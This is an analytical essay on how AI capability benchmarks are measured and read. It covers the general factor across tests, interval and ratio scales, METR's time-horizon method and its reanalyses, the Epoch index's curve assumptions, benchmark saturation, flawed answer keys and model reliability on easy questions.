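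The general factor accounts for more of the variance in language models' scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) estimates its share at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. The paper describes this result as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. An earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac found 66%.

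These percentages need a baseline. If *K* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the common factor accounts for this share of the variation:

(1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *K*

With five completely unrelated tests, it would still account for 20%. With five tests that correlate at 0.71, it accounts for 77%.

A common factor also doesn't show that models have broad ability, because the percentage describes only how differences between models go together across tests. If ten models scored from 1% to 10% and kept the same order on every test, the common factor would be very strong, though none of them could do much. There would be no common factor if all ten scored between 88% and 92% on every test and the differences were random, even though every model would be good at everything tested.

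Krakauer reports that the factor fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived, and takes this as a sign that models are becoming more specialized. Krakauer acknowledges that the first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, so the drop may not be real. Even if it is, it doesn't mean that models became generally less capable.

Krakauer also removed the common factor from the five-benchmark scores and found that the remainders were mostly negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24. The calculation itself produces most of this pattern, so it is weak evidence that models that gained in one skill lost in another. When every test contributes almost equally to the common factor, as here, each model's five remainders must add up to nearly zero, so a high one must be offset by lower ones. The average correlation among five such remainders will be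 about −1 ÷ 4, or −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with hard science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming tasks (0.53).

Test scores can share a common factor without a single general ability behind it. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests would correlate if each drew on many small, unrelated skills and the selections overlapped. Imagine 100 independent skills, with each test adding up 80 of them chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 64 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 64 ÷ 80, or 0.8, close to the average of 0.82 that Krakauer found across eight benchmarks. Language models could easily fit this description, since they learn a huge variety of things from much the same text. Whether Spearman or Thomson is right hardly matters for predicting how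 a model will do on another ordinary test. It does matter for a task that depends on a skill the benchmarks don't test, because on Thomson's account a high overall score doesn't show that the model has that skill.

The factor could also reflect how developers build models. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for model size. Kearns then fitted a model in which size raises several separate capabilities, which in turn affect scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the model described the data more simply than the usual factor models. It also predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than methods based only on size and performance trends.

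Larger models may do better on everything because they have more general ability, so size isn't necessarily a rival explanation. The useful question is whether some models still do better across benchmarks than others of the same size and generation. Krakauer partly addressed this by subtracting the average improvement over time from each score. The common factor still accounted for 77% of the remaining variation, so it doesn't come only from newer models being better. But companies release large and small models in the same month, so size could account for much of that remaining variation.

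Test design probably explains some of the agreement as well. Benchmarks share formats and sometimes items, and developers who train a model to answer multiple-choice questions raise its scores on every test that uses them. Kearns argues that many separate measurements should improve an estimate even if each has problems, by the law of large numbers. This works only for problems the measurements don't share. If each test has an error of typical size *e*, and the errors on any two tests correlate at ρ, the average of *n* tests has an error of:

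*e* × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *n*)

If the errors of 59 tests were unrelated, the average of the tests would have only 13% of the error of a single test. If the errors correlated at 0.3, the average would have 56%, and adding more tests would not bring it below 55%. An average of just four tests with unrelated errors would have less error, at 50%.

The best evidence of a general ability therefore comes from tasks that have little in common and that nobody built the system to do. A table of AI programs and tests from 1997 would have been almost empty, because Deep Blue could only play chess, and researchers could not have calculated a common factor. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, worked out the rules of an unfamiliar game once it could keep its earlier reasoning, and reconstructed long hidden formulas by writing code. OpenAI did not build it specially for any of these tasks.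 Shared test items and skill at multiple choice cannot explain these results, because a proof, a game and a program have no answer format in common. Shared training could explain them, but only if it produces skills that work well beyond the tasks in it, which is much of what people mean by a general ability. This ability is still uneven, since the same model almost never extended the longest of those formulas when it had to work without code.

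## Whether scores can measure distance

The Epoch Capabilities Index places each model on a single scale. People use scales like this to say that one model was a bigger advance than another, that progress has sped up, or that AI is most of the way to human ability. These claims make sense only if equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts of progress, and a test can rank models correctly without having that property.

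### Kinds of scale

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a marathon show who beat whom, but not whether the gap between first and second was one second or ten minutes. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts anywhere on the scale. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is only the freezing point of water, and in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so multiples make sense. A 20-metre rope is twice as long as a 10-metre rope, whether they are measured in metres or feet.

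Each kind of scale allows certain conversions, and a statement is meaningful on that scale only if it stays true after all of them:

| Scale | Example | Allowed conversions | A statement that stays true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Places in a race | Any that keep the order | A is ahead of B |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | A new zero and a new unit | The gap from A to B is twice the gap from B to C |
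| Ratio | Length | A new unit | A is twice as long as B |

A test score is on a ratio scale as a count of right answers, since 8 is twice 4, but it is much weaker as a measure of ability. Suppose one pupil gets 8 out of 10 arithmetic questions right and another gets 4. If the teacher adds ten easy questions that both can answer, the scores become 18 and 14 out of 20. The same pupil is still ahead, but the gap has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 20 even though neither pupil has changed.

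Measuring the distance still to go also requires an end point. A score of 100% is the highest possible, but the ability the test measures may extend well beyond that.

### Rankings on a remade test

Models scored lower on a remade version of the ImageNet test, but their ranking changed little. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new photographs from the website that had supplied the originals, chose pictures from around the same years, and had online workers check the labels in the same way. The best model on the original test fell from 83% to 72% and from first place to third.

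They also remade CIFAR-10, a test with smaller pictures. On the old test, one of the weaker neural networks had scored 93.5% and the best had scored 98.4%, a gap of 4.9 points. On the new pictures, the same two networks scored 85.2% and 95.5%, a gap of 10.3 points, about twice as large.

The scores did keep more than their order. Across the ImageNet models, a straight line described the change well:

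new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

This conversion is linear, like the one from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Models at 60%, 70% and 80% on the old test would score about 46%, 58% and 69% on the new one, so equal steps remain equal. Models' error rates differ between the two tests, but roughly the same gaps between models are large on both. This agreement provides more information than a ranking alone, though it may not hold for tests that differ more than these two did.

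A statement such as "this model gets 17% of pictures wrong" depends heavily on how the pictures were chosen. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from one pool of photographs, all with correct labels. The sets differed in how readily workers had matched the pictures to their labels. Average accuracy was 12 points below the original test on one set and 2 points above it on another. This 14-point difference was about as large as the range in accuracy across nearly all the neural networks they tested.

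Moritz Hardt builds on results like these in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, where he argues that the main scientific product of a benchmark is a ranking of models, not a measurement of any one of them. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an argument by Salaudeen and Hardt that rankings are enough to justify using a benchmark like ImageNet to track engineering progress. An engineer choosing between two designs only needs to know which is better. Rankings can also change the direction of a field. Quanta Magazine recounts that a benchmark run by a US defence agency in 1987 showed AI methods for speech recognition doing no better than "dumb" statistical ones, a result that helped bring on a long decline in funding.

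A ranking cannot measure the pace of progress. Suppose a company has a model far better than any rival's. Releasing it in one go adds one place to the top of the ranking, while releasing a hundred small improvements on the way to the same model adds a hundred places, even though the company has made the same progress in both cases.

### The missing y-axis

Gregory Lewis uses this example in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay starts with two popular charts of AI progress. Epoch AI's index rises in a fairly straight line, which suggests steady improvement, while METR's time horizon curves steeply upward, which suggests an explosion. Lewis argues that the two charts are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, and that neither axis is an interval scale of capability.

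Chess ratings come closer to having a real unit. A player rated 100 points above an opponent has about 1.8 to 1 odds of winning, whether both are beginners or both are grandmasters. But these are equal steps in the odds of winning, not necessarily in skill. The best chess programs never lose to people, yet Lewis doubts anyone would call them infinitely better at chess. Similarly, a model might beat another on 99.9% of coding tests without being a thousand times better at programming.

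Epoch AI's index rests on a further assumption. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, which does no harm on an interval scale. Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150, only because it changed the scale. The sizes of the gaps, however, come from the logistic curve that the index uses to turn benchmark scores into capabilities. On that curve, models that score 27% and 88% on the same benchmark are three units apart. Another S-shaped curve would give another gap. The table compares three, with the unit set in each case so that going from 27% to 50% counts as 1:

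| Curve | 27% to 50% | 27% to 88% | 95.3% to 98.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (from the bell curve) | 1 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Logistic | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Cauchy (approaches 0% and 100% very slowly) | 1 | 3.9 | 12 |

The choice of curve matters little in the middle of the range, but near the top it can make a small step look large. The Cauchy curve is an extreme choice, and enough data might rule it out. Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem because it would change the details of the chart but not the overall trend. But replacing every index value with the model's rank would hardly change the trend either, because the two correlate at about 0.97. The steady rise on the chart is therefore weak evidence about the sizes of the steps.

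The essay's larger worry is that researchers design benchmarks around current models. Many benchmarks released since 2024 consist of problems with several steps, which separate models more sharply. If one model gets 95% of single steps right and another gets 98%, they are three points apart on a one-step test. On 20-step problems, where one mistake spoils the answer, they would score 36% and 67%. If a field moves from one-step to multi-step tests, progress could appear to speed up even if models kept improving at the same rate.

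The index allows for this by estimating a separate steepness for each benchmark. That works if the benchmarks' S-curves differ only in position and steepness, which Lewis doubts.

According to Lewis's summary, the research group Epoch AI concedes in its FAQ that other things people care about may not rise in step with the index. But it maintains that the index is linear in capability, or at least in how impressive models are, and that a change in its trend shows a real change in pace. When Epoch AI compared the index with other measures, the index sped up in about 2024, as did a chart of time horizons and a version of the index that used only mathematics benchmarks, but WeirdML, a single machine-learning benchmark, did not.

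This agreement would be strong evidence if the measures were independent. Lewis points out that METR's collection of tasks also changes from single actions to longer problems partway up the scale, so all the measures that show a speedup may share the same flaw. The essay describes this explanation as consistent with the data but far from conclusive. The data do not yet show whether models began improving faster in 2024, the tests changed, or both.

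Early thermometers had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol expand at slightly different rates as they warm, so thermometers that agreed at two points disagreed in between, and nobody could tell which thermometer's degrees marked equal steps in temperature. Physicists eventually settled the question with a theory of heat. Lewis thinks something similar could happen for AI but doesn't expect it soon, partly because AI has few fixed points comparable to the freezing and boiling of water.

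### How METR measures time horizons

METR uses human working time as its unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the method, which used 228 software tasks before METR's latest update. The tasks range from looking up a fact to work that would take a person more than a day. Software engineers typically make a total of about four attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of 20 and 80 minutes, for example, is 40 minutes. METR could not get valid timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

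Each AI model then attempts the tasks several times, with the same instructions and an automatic scorer. METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = s(*a* × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, *a* is a steepness, and s is the logistic curve. When *t* equals *h*, the part in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes, with a steepness of 1 and logarithms to base 2, so that each doubling of *t* is one step:

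| Human time for the task | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88% |
| 30 minutes | 73% |
| 60 minutes | 50% |
| 2 hours | 27% |
| 4 hours | 12% |

A horizon of five hours means that a model succeeds at about half of the tasks in the collection that take people five hours. It doesn't mean that the model can work alone for five hours, because the formula doesn't include the time the model takes.

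A model that succeeds at 50% of five-hour tasks probably solves some of them nearly every time and fails at others nearly every time, for reasons other than their length. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task several times, it always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases. If the chance of success depended only on the task's length, as in the simple formula, this would happen in about 60% of cases.

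Because one curve is fitted to the whole range of tasks, a model's horizon can fall when it does better on some of them. In Lewis's example, counting all the short tasks Claude Opus 4.6 failed as successes would lower its 50% horizon by about 25%, because the best-fitting curve would become steeper and cross 50% at a shorter task. METR (2026) acknowledged a related problem in January: getting better at very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, because both horizons come from the same curve.

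### One step in minutes and in doublings

Lewis gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, a time horizon of 719 minutes. If progress were measured in minutes, this minor upgrade would count as 426 minutes of progress, more than the 293 minutes from all earlier work in AI.

In doublings, the step is much smaller:

log₂(719 ÷ 293) ≈ 1.3

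The horizon doubled about 6.2 times between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and Opus 4.5, at 293 minutes. Measured in doublings, Opus 4.6 added about a fifth of that gain, which sounds far more plausible. Both calculations use the same two measurements and differ only in what counts as an equal step.

One argument for measuring progress in doublings of the horizon is that the time people need tends to rise exponentially as a task gets harder for them. An adult who knows the multiplication tables answers in a second, while a child may need a minute to work out the same product, but few people would call the adult 60 times as good at mathematics. Lewis reports that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it had hired when both did the same tasks from METR's code. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, each doubling of the horizon is a roughly equal step in difficulty,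 and the steep curve on METR's chart becomes nearly a straight line. Each doubling has corresponded to a score about six percentage points higher on METR's collection of tasks.

This is a good reason not to treat minutes as units of capability. It doesn't prove that doublings are equal steps in ability, because it relies partly on intuitions about how much better one person is than another, which Lewis accepts may be misleading. For someone who pays for work by the hour, though, minutes may be the right unit if the model can do the work.

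The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is also very uncertain on either scale. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a margin of error of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Even if the 293-minute estimate for Opus 4.5 were exact, the step could be anything from 0.1 to 3.8 doublings. This is mainly because METR's collection contained few tasks hard enough to challenge the newest models.

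### Checks on the trend

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether METR's tasks get harder for AI by the same amount each time the time a person needs doubles, as the standard method assumes. They dropped that assumption and used the results of 26 AI models to estimate how difficulty changes with human time. A task that only the strongest models solve counts as difficult, however long it takes a person. Their version predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the standard method did by all 12 of their measures.

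Difficulty for AI rose fairly steadily with task length over most of the range, but hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model in the flat part could double its horizon several times by improving only slightly. This mostly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, and the estimates for the newest models barely changed.

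The same analysis gave METR's chart some unexpected support. The method also estimates each model's ability from its results on all the tasks. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted these abilities on a suitable scale, they almost exactly matched METR's published horizons, and matched them better than the corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good picture of ability, although its axis is labelled with horizons. In this statistical model, steps in ability are equal in the sense that each multiplies a model's odds of solving any given task like METR's by the same amount, as a step in chess rating does for the odds of winning.

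ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, objected that METR treats its estimate of how long each task takes people as exact, although it may rest on a few successful attempts or an expert's guess. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the margins of error on models' horizons by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the times of those who succeed understate the difficulty of a task that many people fail. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

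The doubling time, however, moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is what the arithmetic predicts. If all the human times are too short by a factor of 2.3, all the horizons are too, and the factor cancels when one horizon is divided by another:

log₂((2.3 × 719) ÷ (2.3 × 293)) = log₂(719 ÷ 293)

The factor doesn't cancel if the error changes with the length of the task. Suppose METR used average engineers for its 10-minute tasks but engineers twice as fast for its 10-hour ones. An average engineer would need 20 hours for the long tasks, so a model's horizon that appeared to grow from 10 minutes to 10 hours, or 5.9 doublings, would really have doubled 6.9 times. Progress would be 17% faster than it looked. ErnestScribbler calls this the one bias that the published data cannot rule out, and has asked METR for the figures needed to test it. More long tasks with proper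 timings would help too. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks it expected to take people eight hours or more.

The choice of tasks had a larger effect on the doubling time. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 consequently shortened from 165 days to 131. The period matters as well:

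| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

These figures all come from METR's January update, and none of them is wrong. They show that a doubling time is reliable only for a stated set of tasks and period. Statistical choices also matter more as models fail fewer of the tasks. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its calculations had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had affected earlier models less. This correction probably explains why METR gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes in January and Lewis gives it 293.

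On 20 November 2026 METR published results from an enlarged collection with far longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities needed for AI research are still growing fast but getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, though models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. Exponential growth has therefore held through a large change in the tasks, which supports the trend better than any reanalysis of the old data could.

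Horizons also depend on the subject. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a well-known set of mathematical programming puzzles and describes the resulting horizons as benchmark-specific summaries. They depend on which people set the human times and on the kind of task, so a one-hour horizon on one set of tasks isn't interchangeable with a one-hour horizon on another.

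### Tasks that take weeks

The unit may change its meaning as tasks get longer. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that a one-hour job, such as finding the cause of a failed test, is almost impossible to divide among several people, while a month-long job can usually be divided. A school test of a hundred questions may take nearly an hour, but it is a hundred tasks of half a minute each. If large software projects are like that, a model that can reliably do two weeks' work might be able to do projects of almost any length, and its horizon would rise sharply without much change in its ability.

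Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project into pieces that people can do without seeing the whole might take two months. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed using the time a large team would need instead of the time one person would. A project that splits easily would then count as shorter, and so less difficult, than one that depends on a single long train of thought.

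Nguyen and Fithian make a similar point from their data, in which difficulty for AI was flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. There could be another flat stretch, or a steep one, beyond a day, and the past trend can't show whether there is. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted four plausible curves to METR's results. The curves fit the data about equally well and were similar for the past, but their forecasts were very different.

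### Statements about pace that survive a change of scale

Converting scores to another scale doesn't change how models rank, as long as the conversion keeps the scores in the same order. If Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on the same tasks, it did better whether the scores are in minutes, doublings or index points. Such a conversion also doesn't change which model first passed a given level, or when.

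Some gaps between scores can be measured in time instead of points. Suppose one company's best model in December matches what a rival's best model scored in June. The company is six months behind on that test, however the scores are converted. Recht and colleagues measured the drop on the remade ImageNet in this way. With five guesses allowed per image, the best model of 2018 fell from 96% to 90%, about the level that winners of the original contest had reached in 2013 and 2014. The drop was equal to roughly five years of progress. A lag measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's level, but not how long the follower will take to catch up.

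A doubling time stays the same only if every value is multiplied by the same factor, as when METR reports horizons in hours instead of minutes, or when all its human times are wrong by the same factor. The claim that the horizon on METR's tasks has been doubling every few months is therefore well supported, but the same claim about AI capability is not, because it requires a scale on which capability has a true zero, and nobody has one. If each doubling of the horizon is one equal step in ability, the same results show ability rising at a steady rate.

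Claims that progress has sped up are the hardest to support, because they compare gains at different points on the scale. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, is a recent example. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that scores on AECI, Anthropic's benchmark measure, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Suppose an index gains 10 points in one year and 19 in the next. If a point near the top represents about half as much capability as a point lower down, the pace has not changed. METR thought that AI had probably caused much of the speed-up but had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate may well be right, but nobody can confirm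 it from the index alone.

Some rough comparisons of size are still possible. Lewis notes that people can often tell that one gap is larger than another without a unit, and judges the difference in how democratic the United States and North Korea are to be far larger than the difference between Iceland and the United States. Similarly, the gap between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 is surely larger than the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, because it contains the smaller gap. Comparing two gaps that don't overlap takes more care, and is safest when very different tests agree and the difference is large.

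Reading scores as distance is well supported when it means listing particular things that a system still cannot do, but much less so when those things are added up into a total distance. A model that scores 60% on a benchmark is not 60% of the way to the ability being tested, and a model with a 12-hour time horizon is not 7% of the way to one that can do a month's work. Going from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours requires 3.8 doublings, which would take about 16 months at the rate METR measured for the period since 2023, or about two years at the rate for 2019 to 2025. Both forecasts assume that a doubling remains as easy beyond a day as it has been below one.

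## What a beaten test leaves unmeasured

Even ranking models requires score differences larger than chance would produce. MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from astronomy to international law, separated models easily when it appeared in 2020. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. In 2025, GPT-4.1 scored only about four points higher than GPT-4. The leading models were by then all between 88% and 93%, so close that the differences could be noise, and companies stopped reporting the score.

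### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest level that seems attainable. If the best models are tied at 30%, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may separate the scores again. A benchmark may still distinguish models that all outscore people, so reaching human level is not enough for saturation.

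To measure saturation, they compare the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in that gap:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the gap

saturation = e^(−R²)

The result is 1 if the two models tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level.

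This count depends heavily on how the study calculates the standard error. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, it treats a test with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. Suppose the best model scores 92% on 10,000 questions and the fifth scores 90%. The usual formula gives a saturation of practically 0, but the study's formula treats the test as having 100 questions and gives 0.78. Switching to the usual formula kept the benchmarks in much the same order, but only 18% of them stayed in the same band out of five. The study also uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which all the leading models do equally badly can count as saturated. The study is therefore a better guide to which benchmarks are most saturated than to how many are.

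Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, and expert-made benchmarks resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. But the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, so age may explain part of the difference. Models have since beaten ARC-AGI, one of the expert-made benchmarks that had resisted saturation.

Keeping the test data private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Even if secrecy keeps answers from leaking, models can still get better at the task. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is good news when the test is valid and the models have mastered what it measures.

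A model with a near-perfect score can still fall short of the highest possible score, of what people can do, or of reliable performance. These gaps can differ a lot in size.

### The highest possible score

A model that answers every question correctly can still score below 100% if the answer key contains errors. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so Lee puts the highest legitimate score at around 93%. By that estimate, GPT-4.1's score of about 90% was about three points short of the maximum. A model that scored 99% would probably have learned the mistakes in the key.

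A faulty answer key can also make the gap look too small. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) report in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the fixes that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from a typical leading agent. At that rate, an agent with a score of 78% has really solved about 64% of the problems. Neighbouring agents on the leaderboard typically differed by 0.2 to 0.4 points, far less than this error of about 14 points.

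A benchmark's scoring rule can also set the maximum too low. Many benchmarks for AI agents give one point for reaching a reference result and nothing extra for beating it. Dong and colleagues re-scored published results from eight agent benchmarks to see what this hides. Their main example is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which entrants try to find the best solution they can, such as an efficient delivery route. ALE-Bench's usual graded scores divide the top ten models into three groups that differ by more than chance. When Dong and colleagues instead gave a pass for reaching the median human contestant's score, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, and the top ten became a single group.

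Graded credit brought back the three groups without any new problems. For results such as speed, where higher is better, Dong and colleagues use this formula:

score = log(result ÷ baseline) ÷ log(reference ÷ baseline)

Negative scores count as 0, and scores above 3 count as 3. If the reference solution makes a program twice as fast as the baseline, a model that also doubles the speed scores 1. A model that makes the program four times as fast scores 2, and one that makes it at least eight times as fast scores 3, though all three would get the same mark on a pass-or-fail test.

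Raising the pass mark did not work as well, because a single pass mark only distinguishes between models that perform close to it. When Dong and colleagues required models to match the contest winner, the newest models split into two groups, but 89% of the models released before 2026 scored zero on every problem.

Graded credit helps mainly when many attempts beat the reference. The table shows how many groups Dong and colleagues could distinguish among the leading models:

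| Benchmark | Attempts that beat the reference | Groups with pass or fail | Groups with graded credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 48% | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | 71% | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster existing software) | 36% | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | 11% | 4 | 3 |

Dong and colleagues also re-ran 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of jobs that agents do by typing commands. In one, the agent had to speed up a financial calculation. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every time, but Claude's typical speed-up was 10.9 times and the others' was 1.3 times, about the same as the reference solution's. Over all 13 tasks, however, graded credit separated only one pair of these models, and it did not separate that pair when they counted only passing attempts. Many tasks also have no quantity to grade. Only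 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks compare a quantity with a threshold, and Dong and colleagues found none that did in a sample of 30 from SWE-bench Verified, where the tests check only whether a fix works.

### One person, four people and sixteen tries

The gap between a model and people depends on which people take the test and how researchers combine their answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can reliably answer easy questions. It has 544 questions, more than half with a picture. One asks how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, with an original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models six tries at every question, without tools.

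Four people also answered each original question, with only pen and paper or a plain notepad. They were right 90.8% of the time, usually in about a minute. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right on 97.8% of single tries over the full set, so it did better than an individual person on a test meant to be easy for people. But at least three of the four people solved each original question, so people score 100% if a question counts as solved when most of them get it right.

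That 100% was a condition for keeping the question. Individuals were right only 80.3% of the time before Kelly and colleagues dropped questions that fewer than three people had solved. Some of the remaining questions probably met the condition by luck, so new testers might do slightly worse than 90.8%. Most of the human errors were slips. For example, three out of four people missed or added one when asked to list the capital letters in a sentence.

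GPT-6.2 Astra's distance from the standard ranges from 7 points above it to nearly 8 points below:

| Standard | Required | GPT-6.2 Astra | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible score, one try | 100% | 97.8% | 2.2 points below |
| One person, one try | 90.8% | 97.8% | 7.0 points above |
| Most of a group of four people | 100% | 97.8% | 2.2 points below |
| Right on all 16 tries at a family | 100% | 92.4% | 7.6 points below |

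The last row shows reliability. To pass a family, a model has to answer each of its four questions correctly four times out of four. Kelly and colleagues estimate this from the six tries at each question. A single mistake lowers the estimate a lot, because four tries chosen at random from the six would leave it out only a third of the time. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but passed only 86% of families on average.

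If a model made random mistakes on 3% of tries, it would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The top models did much better than this because their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, an extreme case, had a 97.9% chance of solving a question at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of solving it all four times. It got nearly every question either always right or always wrong, so its shortfall has little to do with inconsistency between tries. Averaged over the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries.

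Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, since they solve at least one question in almost every family. But one correct answer out of four is a low standard for showing that a model has the ability. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models got that variant wrong on 78 of 108 tries, but made only 11 mistakes on the other three questions combined. Most of the models could not handle something about that variant, although it was meant to require the same skill as the others.

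Nobody tested whether people are consistent. A person with a 90.8% chance of being right on each try would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because people's mistakes are also likely to fall on particular questions. The test therefore shows that models fall short of perfect consistency, but not that they are less consistent than people.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. This is partly because 58% of the questions include a picture, but visual errors were still more common than that share would predict. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of families it passed fell from 98% to 55% in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 70% to 67% in vision. People, by contrast,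 did best on questions about pictures.

### Choosing questions that models fail

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They applied a similar rule to the variants, using seven models. This filtering makes the exam useful for finding weaknesses, but not for estimating how often models fail at easy tasks in general. A model that gets 3% of these questions wrong would probably get fewer wrong on easy questions that weren't filtered this way.

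A single failure may also be bad luck. If each of the five models had a 1% chance of a random slip on each try, 20 tries would include at least one slip about 18% of the time. A question could therefore qualify without being harder than the ones left out.

Selecting questions that a model fails also selects questions with wrong answers in the key. Suppose that 2% of a pool of questions have a wrong answer in the key, and that a good model is marked wrong on all of these and on 3% of the rest. About 40% of the questions it fails would then be ones with a wrong key. Kelly and colleagues therefore checked the questions by hand. Of the 251 families whose original question people had found easy, they removed 115 (46%) for ambiguity, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that had changed the task.

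The selection could affect comparisons between companies too. Of the seven models used for the variants, three were from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the exam was less likely to test for weaknesses found only in OpenAI's models. OpenAI's models later took four of the top six places. They may simply be better, but the selection could have helped them.

None of this undermines the finding that the newest models still fail some easy questions. Kelly and colleagues finished the questions before 16 of the 18 models in the main results came out, so they could not have chosen questions based on those models' failures.

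### Raised standards or better tests

Researchers usually replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, and people disagree about what this shows. Some think critics are raising the standard to avoid ever admitting progress, a habit known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler described it in about 1970. He is often quoted as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet, but Tesler words it in his own CV as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was talking about people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who therefore can't count anything a machine or an animal does as intelligence.

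The opposing view is that each time a machine passes a test, people learn of something the test didn't measure. Both sides cite chess, because critics described Deep Blue's victory as mere calculation.

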